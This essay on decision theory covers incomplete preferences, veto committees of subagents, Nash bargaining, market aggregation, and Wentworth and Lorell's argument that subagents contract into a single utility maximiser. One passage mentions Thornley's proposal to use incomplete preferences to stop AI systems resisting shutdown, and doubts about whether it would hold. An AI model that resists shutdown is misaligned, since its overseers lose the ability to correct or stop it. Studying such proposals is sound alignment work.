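# Agents as committees of subagents: incomplete preferences and bargaining

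## The basic concepts of preference, subagent and bargaining

Economists and decision theorists usually model an agent, such as a person or a firm, as having one ranking of outcomes, expressed by one utility function. Another approach models the agent as a committee of subagents, which are parts with their own goals and some influence over what the whole does. A composite agent is one whose choices result from several subagents under some internal rule. Boards and coalitions are literally composite agents, and some theorists model a single mind the same way.

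Suppose a charitable foundation with two trustees, Mara and Jon, can pay for either a clinic or a library. Mara favours the clinic and Jon the library. The foundation is a veto committee, meaning that it changes its plan only if neither trustee objects. Mara therefore blocks any move from the clinic to the library, and Jon blocks any move from the library to the clinic. Since the foundation won't trade either project for the other, it prefers neither, but it doesn't find them equally good.

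### Preferences and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

A preference relation records, for each pair of options x and y, whether the agent regards x as at least as good as y, written x ≽ y. If x ≽ y but not y ≽ x, the agent strictly prefers x. If both hold, the agent is indifferent. If neither holds, the pair is unranked. The options can be lotteries, where λx + (1 − λ)z stands for x with probability λ and z otherwise.

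In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions on such a relation that together guarantee a utility function. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, sets them out in a compact modern form:

- Completeness: for any x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both.
- Transitivity: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.
- Independence: x ≽ y exactly when λx + (1 − λ)z ≽ λy + (1 − λ)z, for any third option z and any λ between 0 and 1. Mixing the same thing into both sides does not change which side is better.
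- Continuity: the set of probabilities λ at which x is at least as good as the lottery λy + (1 − λ)z includes its own end points, and so does the set at which the lottery is at least as good as x. Rankings do not jump at a limit.

An agent satisfies all four exactly when there is a function u that assigns a number to each outcome, such that x ≽ y if and only if the average of u under x is at least its average under y. Such an agent is an expected utility maximiser. The theorem fixes u up to the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales. It implies nothing about whether the agent consciously aims at u.

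The proof builds the utility function by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for sure and holding a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

The search for p requires complete preferences, and the foundation's example shows how it fails without them. Suppose each trustee values the outcomes on a private scale, as follows.

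| Outcome | Mara | Jon |
|---|---|---|
| Neither project | 0 | 0 |
| Clinic | 3 | 1 |
| Library | 1 | 3 |
| Both projects | 4 | 4 |

Suppose the foundation can trade the clinic for a lottery that funds both projects with probability p and neither otherwise. Mara would accept this trade if p is at least 3/4, and Jon if p is at least 1/4. The foundation needs both to agree, so it will make the trade only if p is at least 3/4. It will trade the lottery for the clinic only if p is at most 1/4. Between those values it refuses both trades, so no single p can serve as the utility of the clinic.

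Incomplete preferences can also leave a gamble without a single price. *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019), a mathematical finance paper, uses a committee as its simple example of a decision maker who cannot compare some outcomes. For such a decision maker, there may be no sure sum exactly as good as a given gamble. The paper therefore uses two sets of sums instead of one sum: those the decision maker would rather have than the gamble, and those it would give up for the gamble.

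### Indifference and preferential gaps

A small improvement to one option distinguishes indifference from a missing ranking. Suppose the clinic comes with a garden that adds 0.1 to its value for each trustee, so that both prefer it to the plain clinic. If the foundation had been indifferent between the plain clinic and the library, transitivity would require it to prefer the clinic with the garden to the library. But Jon values the clinic with the garden at 1.1 and the library at 3, so he still vetoes the switch, which shows that the foundation was not indifferent.

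This is the sweetening test. If an agent still has no preference between two options after one is slightly improved, there is a preferential gap between them. An agent with at least one such gap has incomplete preferences. People plausibly have incomplete preferences too. Someone torn between two careers is often still torn when one of them pays a dollar more. A gap has a limited width, so a large enough bonus closes it. Jon consents once the sweetened clinic is worth at least 3 to him, which takes a bonus of 2 on his scale.

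Unlike indifference, gaps are also not transitive. The foundation does not rank the improved clinic against the library, or the library against the plain clinic, yet it strictly prefers the improved clinic to the plain one. Its final choice can thus depend on where it started, since it keeps its current plan when the alternative is unranked against it.

### Whether rationality requires completeness

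Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about completeness. They conceded that a person may not always be able to say which of two alternatives is better, and remarked that dropping the assumption would lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility". They thought this more complicated and less satisfactory, and did not develop it.

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the economist Robert Aumann developed a parallel to their theory that drops completeness. He thought completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. In his view, it describes real people inaccurately, as some of the other axioms do, but unlike them it is also hard to accept as an ideal. Some choices are hypothetical ones that a person will never face, and others are too complex to judge honestly. He also gave the example of a person who might prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75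 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea, reverse that preference when the odds are 25 to 75, and decline to name the odds at which the two options are equally good. The foundation's refusals between 1/4 and 3/4 have the same form.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers have come to agree that rationality constrains the judgements an agent has but does not require the agent to have a judgement about everything. Most decision theorists still accept a weaker demand, due to Richard Jeffrey, that it should be possible to complete the agent's preferences without breaking any condition that rationality does impose, especially transitivity.

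Whether an agent can have incomplete preferences depends on what a preference is. If preferences only summarize choices, an agent that must choose between the clinic and the library will choose something, and an observer can read a ranking into the result. But if choices derive from preferences, the agent can face that choice without having ranked the two. A veto committee is a clearer example than an undecided person, because none of its members needs to be undecided. Mara and Jon each have complete preferences, and the gap in the committee's preferences comes entirely from the rule that combines theirs.

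### A set of utility functions in place of one

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, gave the vector idea an exact form for lotteries. They replaced the single function u with a set U of utility functions:

x ≽ y if and only if the average of u under x is at least its average under y, for every u in U.

The agent then strictly prefers x to y when every function in the set U rates x at least as high as y and at least one rates it higher. If the functions disagree about which is better, the pair is unranked. For the foundation, U contains Mara's function and Jon's. Economists call this relation Pareto dominance, where one outcome ranks above another if somebody gains by it and nobody loses.

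The theorem runs in both directions. Manolo (2002), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, a pseudonymous draft of the same paper, states it for any compact metric space of prizes, a class that includes every finite list of outcomes and every closed interval of money. A reflexive and transitive relation on lotteries over such prizes satisfies independence and a slightly strengthened continuity axiom exactly when some set of continuous utility functions represents it in this way. An agent that meets every von Neumann–Morgenstern condition except completeness therefore has the preferences of a committee that acts by unanimity, whether or not it has any members. (A broader claim, that some veto committee fits any preferences without cycles, needs its own argument.)

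The geometry behind the result is fairly simple when the number of outcomes is finite. Independence implies that the ranking of two lotteries depends only on how much probability each outcome gains or loses between them. The changes that the agent accepts form a convex cone, meaning that if it accepts two changes, it also accepts their sum and any positive multiple of either. A closed convex cone is the intersection of half-spaces, each of which corresponds to one utility function. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) uses the same geometry for agents that are also unsure of the probabilities, and describes how completeness widens the cone to a whole half-space, leaving only one utility function.

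The set U is not unique. Manolo proved that two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same closed cone of functions, ignoring added constants. Suppose a new trustee joins the foundation and values everything at the average of Mara's and Jon's figures. She objects to a change only if Mara or Jon already does, so her arrival leaves the foundation's preferences unchanged. Even an observer who knows those preferences perfectly therefore cannot tell how many subagents the foundation has.

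Aumann had worked with a single function that gives x a higher number than y if the agent prefers x, and the same number if the agent is indifferent. A higher number does not imply a preference. Such a function gives a completion, which is a full ranking that keeps every preference the agent already has and fills the gaps. In a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1964) withdrew one of the original theorems as false in general and showed that it holds, among other cases, when finitely many linear functions define the preferences. A finite committee of expected utility maximisers meets this condition.

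For the foundation, completions are easy to produce. Give Mara's figures a weight w and Jon's a weight 1 − w, both positive, and add. The clinic scores 1 + 2w and the library 3 − 2w, so the clinic comes out ahead when w is above one half and the library when it is below. Every choice of w respects everything on which the trustees agree, so the foundation passes Jeffrey's test many times over. Nothing in the two utility functions picks out one w, however, because the theorem leaves each trustee's unit arbitrary and gives no meaning to the statement that 3 for Mara equals 3 for Jon. Filling the gap means settling how much each of them counts. (Weighted sums keep the independence axiom; some rules for combining subagents give it up.)

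### Bargaining with an outsider

Bargaining theory begins from a similar veto. In John Nash's 1950 model, an agreement needs everyone's consent, and any party can bring about the disagreement point, which is what each gets without a deal. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) illustrates the model with a country negotiating to join the European Union. The two sides must agree on a tariff t, between 0 and 1, on the country's imports from the Union. The Union's payoff from a deal is 1 − t and the country's is t. If the talks fail, both get 0.

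The Pareto frontier consists of the outcomes from which no party can gain without another losing. Here it contains every deal in which the country is certain to join, since changing t then helps one side and hurts the other. A deal that gave the country only an even chance of joining would lie inside the frontier, because both sides would do better if it were certain to join at the same tariff.

The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. In the example the product is (1 − t) × t, which is largest at t = 1/2, where each side gets 1/2. A party gets better terms if it has a better fallback. If the country could secure 0.2 without a deal, the product would be (1 − t) × (t − 0.2), and the tariff would rise to 0.6. Risk aversion has the opposite effect. If the country's payoff in the original example were the square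 root of t, the tariff would fall from 1/2 to 1/3.

Nash derived the product from four conditions on a bargaining rule:

- The outcome lies on the Pareto frontier.
- Parties in symmetric positions receive equal payoffs.
- Rescaling one party's utility does not change the deal. Doubling the Union's payoffs leaves the tariff at 1/2.
- If some possible agreements disappear and the chosen one remains, it is still the choice.

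The proof for two parties starts by rescaling the payoffs so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the Nash solution is (1, 1). All feasible payoffs then lie on or below the line where the two payoffs sum to 2. In the larger, symmetric problem bounded by that line, the first two conditions select (1, 1), and the fourth implies that (1, 1) is also the solution to the original problem. Without symmetry, the other conditions also allow rules that maximize the product of the parties' gains after raising each gain to an exponent, which Kıbrıs interprets as that party's bargaining power.

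All of this assumes that each party is an expected utility maximiser whose gain is a single number. If the foundation bargains with an outsider, such as a builder who offers to put up either project at a discount, it has no single number to enter into the product. We can either treat Mara and Jon as separate bargainers in a three-party negotiation, or first choose a completion of the foundation's preferences and let it bargain as one party.

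Theorists disagree about which treatment is right because they disagree about whether composite agents keep the gaps in their preferences. Some argue that subagents can all gain by trading concessions across decisions, and that these deals turn the committee into a single utility maximiser. Others reply that an agent can keep its gaps and lose nothing by them, provided it chooses carefully. Theorists also disagree about how members' vetoes affect bargaining with outsiders. An outsider who must satisfy every member may have to offer more than it would offer one person with average tastes, so the veto would benefit the committee. But the outsider may also find that no offer it can make will satisfy them all, in which case the veto leaves both sides without a deal.

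## How a committee with vetoes comes to lack a single utility function

People usually defend modelling an agent as a utility maximiser by citing coherence theorems, according to which, roughly, an agent either acts as if it maximised some utility function or wastes resources. In the standard example, a money pump, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each switch and end up with the original item and less money.

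In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth pointed out that this reasoning only excludes circular preferences. An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid circularity and still have no utility function. Wentworth argued that the natural model of such an agent is a veto committee. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he doubted that such a committee would keep its gaps, but this doesn't affect his 2019 argument about how the gaps arise.

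### The pizza committee

In Wentworth's example, an agent can have a pizza with cheese alone, pepperoni, mushrooms or both toppings. One of its two members cares only about having pepperoni, and the other cares only about having mushrooms. Each pizza has a pair of utilities, with the pepperoni lover's listed first. A member vetoes a change only if it would lower her own utility.

| Pizza held | Trades that pass | Trades that a member vetoes |
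|---|---|---|
| Cheese (0, 0) | Pepperoni, mushroom, both | None |
| Pepperoni (1, 0) | Both | Cheese, mushroom |
| Mushroom (0, 1) | Both | Cheese, pepperoni |
| Both (1, 1) | None | Cheese, pepperoni, mushroom |

We can't reproduce this table by assigning each pizza a single number. If pepperoni and mushroom had different numbers, the agent would trade the one with the lower number for the other, and if their numbers were equal, it would swap freely in either direction. The committee refuses both swaps, so neither case fits.

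The committee also never pays to end up back where it started. Each member vetoes any trade that would make her worse off, so no series of trades can leave a member worse off than at the start. If both members value money, the committee therefore can't return to its original pizza with a penny less, since that would leave both worse off. This argument relies only on the veto, so it holds for any number of members and any list of options.

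### Building a committee from preferences

So far the committee came first and the preferences followed. Wentworth also claimed the converse, that some veto committee fits any acyclic preferences over finitely many options. (Unlike Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem for lotteries, this claim assumes neither independence nor continuity, only that there are no circles.)

To see why it holds, draw an arrow from each option to every option that the agent prefers to it. As there are no circles, we can list the options so that every arrow points forward. If no chain of arrows connects two options, some lists put one of them first and some put the other first. Now collect enough lists for each unranked pair to appear in both orders, and treat each list as a subagent whose utility for an option is its position. The subagents all favour a change exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the old option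 to the new one. For the pizzas, two lists are enough:

- cheese, mushroom, pepperoni, both
- cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both

The order dimension of the preferences is the smallest number of lists needed to represent them. It is also the smallest number of axes on which we can plot the options so that one option ranks above another exactly when it is at least as high on every axis and higher on at least one. Each axis is one subagent's utility. Preferences with order dimension 1 have a single utility function, and the pizza preferences have order dimension 2.

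More toppings require more subagents. If olives are also available, and the agent always wants an extra topping but never gives one up, it needs three subagents, one for each topping. The agent does not rank pepperoni alone against mushroom with olives, so some subagent must rate pepperoni alone higher. Likewise, some subagent must rate mushroom alone above pepperoni with olives. Because the agent always wants an extra topping, no subagent rates a pizza lower for having one. The first subagent must therefore rate pepperoni alone above mushroom alone, and the second must rate them the other way around, so they can't be the same subagent. The same reasoning shows that olives need a third.

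With n toppings there are 2ⁿ pizzas and only n subagents, so the committee is a compact description of the preferences. But if the menu has only the pizzas with one topping and the pizzas missing one topping, there are 2n options (for three or more toppings) and the committee still needs n subagents. The number of subagents can therefore grow in proportion to the number of options, and Wentworth noted that infinitely many options may require infinitely many subagents.

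### Why a gap means keeping what one has

A single list of the pizzas gives what Wentworth called a weak utility function. As in Aumann's version, a higher number does not always mean a preference. Wentworth objects to using one of these functions as the agent's utility because doing so treats a missing preference as one we haven't discovered. One list puts pepperoni above mushroom and another puts it below, as if further study of the agent might reveal which list is right.

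Someone who knew everything about both members of the pizza committee would still find no ranking of pepperoni against mushroom, only that the committee refuses to trade either for the other. Wentworth therefore interpreted the missing ranking as a real preference for whichever topping the committee already has.

This reading depends on the agent already having something. If the committee has a cheese pizza and is offered one of two toppings, no member vetoes either change, and the members' utilities don't determine which topping it will pick. The result may depend on who speaks first or which topping the waiter mentions first. Once the committee has a topping, the veto prevents a switch to the other, so an arbitrary choice becomes permanent. Some cases fall in between, such as when the committee has ordered the mushroom pizza but not yet received it. Keeping the current option is also only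 one possible rule for handling a gap in preferences, which a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* calls the "myopic veto rule".

### Hidden state

Wentworth wanted this reading of gaps because it also covers path dependence, where an agent's preferences depend on how it reached its current situation. He imagined a traveller who prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, DC, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. An observer who records only the two cities sees a preference in each direction, which looks circular.

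The circle disappears if we include the traveller's route in the description of each state. "New York, from DC" and "New York, from Philadelphia" become two states, and so do the two versions of Boston. The route is a hidden state, a variable that affects choices but doesn't appear in the observer's description of the options. No trade can change where the traveller has already come from, so the traveller never moves from one version of New York to the other. Wentworth treated the two versions as unranked.

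The committee construction now works as before. These utilities for two subagents reproduce the traveller's preferences:

| State | First subagent | Second subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, from DC | 0 | 2 |
| New York, from DC | 1 | 3 |
| New York, from Philadelphia | 2 | 0 |
| Boston, from Philadelphia | 3 | 1 |

Both subagents favour New York after DC and Boston after Philadelphia. They disagree about every pair of states with different routes, so the committee does not rank those pairs.

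Splitting states in this way may remove too many cycles. If we count the steps taken as part of the state, even someone who really does pay a penny for each step around A, B and C never returns to the same state, so the cycle disappears here too. A utility function then fits the behaviour, but it rises as the person's money runs out. Acyclic preferences are therefore evidence of good sense only if we have decided beforehand what counts as waste, such as losing money for nothing.

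### Markets without a representative agent

Financial markets are Wentworth's main real-world example of hidden state. A market consists of traders who each control their own holdings and can refuse any trade that would make them worse off. If they do not care what the others hold, the market behaves like a veto committee. It therefore need not maximise a single utility function, although a simple reading of the coherence theorems suggests that it does, because it is very hard to extract money from a market for nothing. The hidden state is the distribution of wealth. Prices may rise and then return to their old level, leaving those who sold at the peak richer. The market's later choices then give more weight to those traders' preferences.

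Nate Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023) recasts a debate with Wentworth and illustrates the point with two traders, Alice and Bob. If a trader has p peppers and m mushrooms, the trader's utility is log₁₀ p + log₁₀₀ m for Alice and log₁₀₀ p + log₁₀ m for Bob. Alice therefore ranks bundles by p²m, and Bob ranks them by pm².

Suppose the market holds 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms in total, and somebody offers it 10 peppers for 10 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, her product rises from 1,000,000 to 1,089,000, and she accepts. If Bob owns nearly everything, his would fall from 1,000,000 to 891,000, and he refuses. If Bob started with 110 peppers and 90 mushrooms, he would make the reverse trade. A utility function for the market's total holdings would therefore have to rank 110 peppers and 90 mushrooms both above and below 100 of each.

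Knowing the price doesn't solve the problem. When a mushroom costs three peppers, Alice is content if she has six times as many peppers as mushrooms, and Bob if he has one and a half times as many. (Soares swapped these ratios, which makes his numerical example wrong, but his point holds once they are corrected.) Suppose Alice has 60 peppers and 10 mushrooms, and Bob has 30 peppers and 20 mushrooms, which are worth the same at that price. Alice would refuse to give up 8 mushrooms for 60 peppers, but Bob would accept.

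Economists discuss this problem in terms of the representative agent, a fictional consumer whose choices match those of a whole population. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argued that there is no plausible formal justification for assuming that a group of maximisers acts like one maximiser. A population may choose x when it could have had y, and later choose y when it could have had x, which a textbook consumer never does. The exceptions are very special. In one, everyone has the same homothetic preferences, meaning that richer people buy the same goods in the same proportions as poorer ones. In another, people have different homothetic preferences, but each person's share of total income never changes.

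Alice and Bob have homothetic preferences, so they lack a representative only because their shares of wealth can change. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024) show in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* that every population with homothetic preferences has an aggregate consumer if that consumer may depend on the distribution of income. This consumer's preferences blend those of the members, weighted by their shares of income. Alice spends two thirds of her budget on peppers and Bob spends one third of his. If Alice has a share s of the income, the aggregate consumer spends (1 + s)/3 of its budget on peppers. The market therefore has a different utility function for each value of s. This supports Wentworth's diagnosis but limits his claim, since such a market would have a single utility function if the shares stayed fixed.

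Other results on representative agents give him less support than their names suggest. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, proved that a group can be represented by an agent with the same kind of utility function as its members only under severe conditions. When people consume private goods, their utilities must be linear in what they consume, which excludes nearly every function economists use for this purpose. The theorem does not rule out that a different kind of utility function could describe the market.

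Soares answered the market example by defining the market's preferences over who owns what. In his view, the market seems to have a hidden state only because we look at totals. This change removes the path dependence, just as adding the route did for the traveller, but leaves the gaps in the market's preferences. In the dialogue, Wentworth's side replies with two offers. The first would take one pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, and the second would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, although accepting both would leave Alice two peppers better off and Bob no worse off. Soares denied that competent traders would let this happen, which is essentially the challenge that led Wentworth to revise his position.

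### Whether the subagents are really there

Wentworth built on the claim that every set of acyclic preferences fits some committee. Because human behaviour depends heavily on its history, he suggested that it approximates the choices of a committee of utility maximisers. He saw this as a theoretical basis for the idea that people have many inner parts that negotiate with one another.

That goes further than the mathematics. The order-dimension argument supplies only a representation, which reproduces an agent's choices, and not the mechanism that produces them. In the traveller example, the first subagent in the table rates every state reached from Philadelphia above every state reached from DC, and the second does the opposite. Nothing in the story suggests that the traveller has two such parts. The table includes two subagents because two is the smallest number that can represent the traveller's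 preferences.

We can't settle the matter from choices either, because different committees can make the same choices. The original pizza committee and the committee built from lists make the same trades, but their members have different preferences. In the first, the pepperoni lover is indifferent between cheese and mushroom, while in the second, both members prefer mushroom to cheese. Wentworth treated the question as empirical. He imagined an AI reading a person's preferences from a complete map of the brain's connections, and asked whether it would find one optimiser or several that negotiate. He thought neither description was likely to be complete, but bet that the second was closer.

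Gaps in preferences can also arise without conflict. An official may be unable to rank a clinic against a library because nobody has surveyed either site, or because the comparison is too complicated to finish. We can still represent her preferences with two subagents who disagree, but she might behave differently from a real committee. A survey could close her gap, whereas Mara and Jon, the foundation's two trustees, might read the same survey and keep vetoing each other's projects. She might also switch from the clinic to the library for a small payment, because no part of her objects to the switch. If real committees turn out to have some further property, such as a tendency to miss joint gains, we can't assume that she has it too.

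Even if a mind has parts, some of them may lack a veto. One reader of *Why Subagents?* asked whether a majority or plurality of subagents would decide which thoughts reach conscious attention, and observed that people often seem to be in a tug-of-war with themselves. Another replied that the veto model needs only some subagents strong enough to block a given decision. If we ignore subagents that are too weak to matter or have no interest in the decision, the rest look like a committee that requires unanimity. This makes the model work in some cases, but the committee's membership then varies from one decision to the next.

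The choice of rule matters a great deal, because having several subagents does not by itself create gaps. If the pizza committee added up its members' utilities with fixed weights, as in the completions of the foundation's preferences, it would have an ordinary utility function. Majority rule can instead produce a circle. Suppose three members rank three pizzas as follows:

- pepperoni, mushroom, olive
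- mushroom, olive, pepperoni
- olive, pepperoni, mushroom

Suppose a committee of three decides by majority vote. Two members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, two prefer mushroom to olive, and two prefer olive to pepperoni. The committee can be money-pumped even though each member's preferences are consistent. If minds work like this, Wentworth's argument doesn't apply to them, because their preferences are cyclic.

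### Choices under uncertainty

The 2019 argument also covers only choices among sure outcomes, for which only the order of each subagent's options matters. When the options are lotteries, the sizes of the utilities matter too, so the original committee and the one built from lists can disagree about a lottery even though they agree about every sure trade. Suppose the agent holds a pepperoni pizza and can exchange it for a 70 per cent chance of both toppings and a 30 per cent chance of plain cheese. In the original committee, the lottery is worth 0.7 to the pepperoni lover and the pepperoni pizza is worth 1, so the pepperoni lover vetoes the exchange. In the committee built from lists, cheese is worth 0 and both toppings are worth 3 to each member, so the lottery is worth 2.1. Pepperoni is worth only 2 to one member and 1 to the other, so the exchange passes.

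Wentworth conjectured that an agent which is hard to exploit under uncertainty also acts like a committee whose members each maximise expected utility and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. He called this "a wide-open problem". Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok had already solved part of it with their theorem, but they assume that the agent obeys independence rather than deriving this from its being hard to exploit. Their lotteries also have known probabilities, so the members can disagree only about what they want. The conjecture would have to cover agents that form their own beliefs and whose preferences depend on the past.

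## Why subagents might contract into a single utility maximiser

A veto committee can't be money-pumped, but it can miss gains that all its members want. For example, the traders Alice and Bob each vetoed one of two offers that together would have brought them two free peppers. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Soares argued that competent traders would accept both offers, and Alice would then give Bob one of the peppers.

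Soares thought subagents could reach a deal even without side payments. Suppose a market made up of Alice and Bob is about to receive one of two offers, with equal probability. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1. In the other, Bob gains $1,000,000 and Alice loses $1. If Alice and Bob wait to see the offer, whoever stands to lose a dollar vetoes it. If they agree beforehand to accept either, each can expect to gain almost $500,000.

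Wentworth came to accept this, and in *Why Not Subagents?* he and David Lorell turned it into a general argument against his earlier position. They claim that subagents with vetoes have a reason to sign contracts that fill the gaps in the committee's preferences, until the committee acts as a single utility maximiser. They credit the idea to Soares and offer an intuitive sketch that they hope someone else will make rigorous. They wrote it up because the philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown, and that method may not be reliable if the gaps tend to close.

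### A contract about pizza

Wentworth and Lorell cast themselves as the committee. They have to share a pizza, and they value the toppings as follows.

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Over a few rounds, someone offers them a randomly chosen pizza in exchange for the one they have. They swap only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. They therefore never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both would like the result.

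The contract removes these two vetoes. Before any offers arrive, John agrees to allow trades of mushroom for anchovy, and David agrees to allow trades of anchovy for pepperoni. The committee now has a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

The post doesn't say how often each offer arrives, so we chose the probabilities in this example. Suppose the two start with mushroom or anchovy, with probability 1/2 each. They then get one offer, either anchovy or pepperoni, again with probability 1/2 each. This gives four equally likely cases.

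| Start | Offer | Result without the contract | Result with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | Anchovy | Mushroom | Anchovy |
| Mushroom | Pepperoni | Pepperoni | Pepperoni |
| Anchovy | Anchovy | Anchovy | Anchovy |
| Anchovy | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Pepperoni |

The contract raises David's average utility from 2.25 to 2.5 and John's from 1.75 to 2. The chance of anchovy stays at 1/2. The only overall change is that a 1/4 chance of mushroom becomes a 1/4 chance of pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom.

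However, they gain only on average. If they start with mushroom and the offer is anchovy, the contract leaves John with a utility of 1 when his veto would have kept him at 2. At that moment he would like his veto back, so the contract works only if something holds him to it. (Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has objected that mergers of this kind need trust.)

### Randomising the contract

Giving up both vetoes completely does not always benefit both members. Suppose the two start with mushroom 1/4 of the time and anchovy 3/4, with the same offers as before. John's veto now matters in one case out of eight, and David's in three out of eight. Without a contract, David averages 2.625 and John 1.375. If both give up their vetoes, John rises to 2 but David falls to 2.5, so David won't sign.

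Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. As soon as the members sign, a random draw settles whether each of them gives up his veto for good. They set the probabilities so that the contract leaves the overall chance of anchovy unchanged. In this case John always gives up his veto and David does so with probability 1/3:

- John's concession adds 1/8 to the chance of anchovy.
- David's concession removes 1/3 × 3/8, which is also 1/8.
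- The chance of mushroom falls from 1/8 to zero, and the chance of pepperoni rises from 1/8 to 1/4.

David now averages 2.75 and John 1.5, so each gains 0.125.

Suitable probabilities exist whenever both disputed swaps sometimes come up. Anchovy becomes steadily more common as John's probability of conceding rises, and steadily less common as David's does. Suppose both always concede. If anchovy is then rarer than without a contract, we can lower David's probability until anchovy is as common as before. If it is more common, we can lower John's instead.

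One reader of the post objected that a randomised contract often fails to complete the move from mushroom to pepperoni. With a series of offers, the committee may go from mushroom to anchovy and then stop, because David can still veto the move to pepperoni. The reply was that any contract that makes both members better off in expectation is enough to show that the gaps in the committee's preferences are a disadvantage, even if a better contract is available. Stopping at anchovy also isn't a loss for both members, since David prefers anchovy to pepperoni.

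### Strong incompleteness

The general argument needs only three options. Preferences are strongly incomplete if the agent prefers option B to option A but has no preference between either of them and a third option, C. In the pizza example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. The foundation's preferences are also strongly incomplete, as are any others with a preferential gap, as long as the slightly improved option from the sweetening test is available.

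If preferences are strongly incomplete, the randomised contract applies. With some probability the agent starts to prefer C to A, and with some probability it starts to prefer B to C. With the right probabilities, C stays as likely as before, while B becomes more likely and A less likely.

Wentworth and Lorell show that preferences that are not strongly incomplete already fit a utility function. Two options belong to the same group when the agent has no preference between them. Suppose the agent prefers X to Y, and X′ is in the same group as X. The agent must rank X′ against Y, since otherwise X′ would be unranked against both X and Y, which is strong incompleteness. It can't prefer Y to X′, because it would then also prefer X to X′, so it must prefer X′ to Y. The same reasoning covers the members of Y's group, so the agent prefers everything in X's group to everything in Y's. We can then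 number the groups from worst to best and use the numbers as utilities.

A textbook maximiser would swap freely between options with equal utility, while a committee may refuse to swap in either direction. Wentworth and Lorell consider this difference unimportant in practice, because a maximiser might also need a small incentive before it trades.

The two results together give an equilibrium argument. Strongly incomplete preferences are unstable because the members can all gain in expectation from a further contract. Only preferences without strong incompleteness are stable, and an agent with such preferences is a utility maximiser. When the preferences have many gaps, the argument does not determine which completion the members will choose. They have to bargain over it, and Wentworth and Lorell say that the committee ends up with an inferior result only if the bargaining breaks down.

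The argument has less force when some trades can never happen. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, a reader imagined that only one of John and David can survive, and that the survivor might be free or in prison. The pair prefers John alive and free to John alive in prison, but it ranks neither against David surviving, so its preferences are strongly incomplete. A contract could improve on these preferences only if the pair could move from John in prison, to John dead and David alive, to John free. Nobody can offer the last step, which would require bringing John back to life. In such cases the committee neither loses nor gains by completing its preferences.

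### Harsanyi's theorem

So far the contract has given the committee only a ranking of pizzas, but to choose among lotteries it also needs to know how much better one pizza is than another. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) found what form a group's utility function must take. Mongin (1994) calls this result, the aggregation theorem, one of the most fascinating of early social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective one.

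The theorem assumes that every member is an expected utility maximiser, that the group is one too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

These assumptions allow negative weights. We can choose non-negative weights if the group also regards one lottery as at least as good as another whenever every member does.

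To prove this, we describe each lottery by its average utility to David and its average utility to John. If two lotteries have the same pair of averages, both members are indifferent between them, so the group is as well. The group's utility therefore depends only on the pair. If we mix two lotteries, their pairs and their group utilities mix in the same proportions. This makes the group's utility a linear function of the pair, so it must be a multiple of David's average plus a multiple of John's plus a constant.

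A group that departs from a weighted sum can choose something that all its members like less than another option. *Group Decisions with Multiple Criteria* (Baucells and Sarin, 2002) gives an example with two people who value sums of money as follows.

| Sum | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 0 |
| $200 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| $500 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| $1,000 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose they agree that $500 is worth 0.55 to them as a pair. This implies a weight of 0.8 for Person 1 and 0.2 for Person 2, so $200 must be worth 0.24 to the pair. If they set it at 0.32 instead, they get into trouble with these two gambles:

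- Gamble L gives a 60 per cent chance of $500 and otherwise nothing. It is worth 0.30 to Person 1, 0.45 to Person 2 and 0.33 to the pair.
- Gamble M gives a 75 per cent chance of $200, a 12 per cent chance of $1,000 and otherwise nothing. It is worth 0.27 to Person 1, 0.42 to Person 2 and 0.36 to the pair.

Both people prefer L, but the pair chooses M. With $200 at 0.24, M is worth only 0.30 to the pair, and the conflict disappears.

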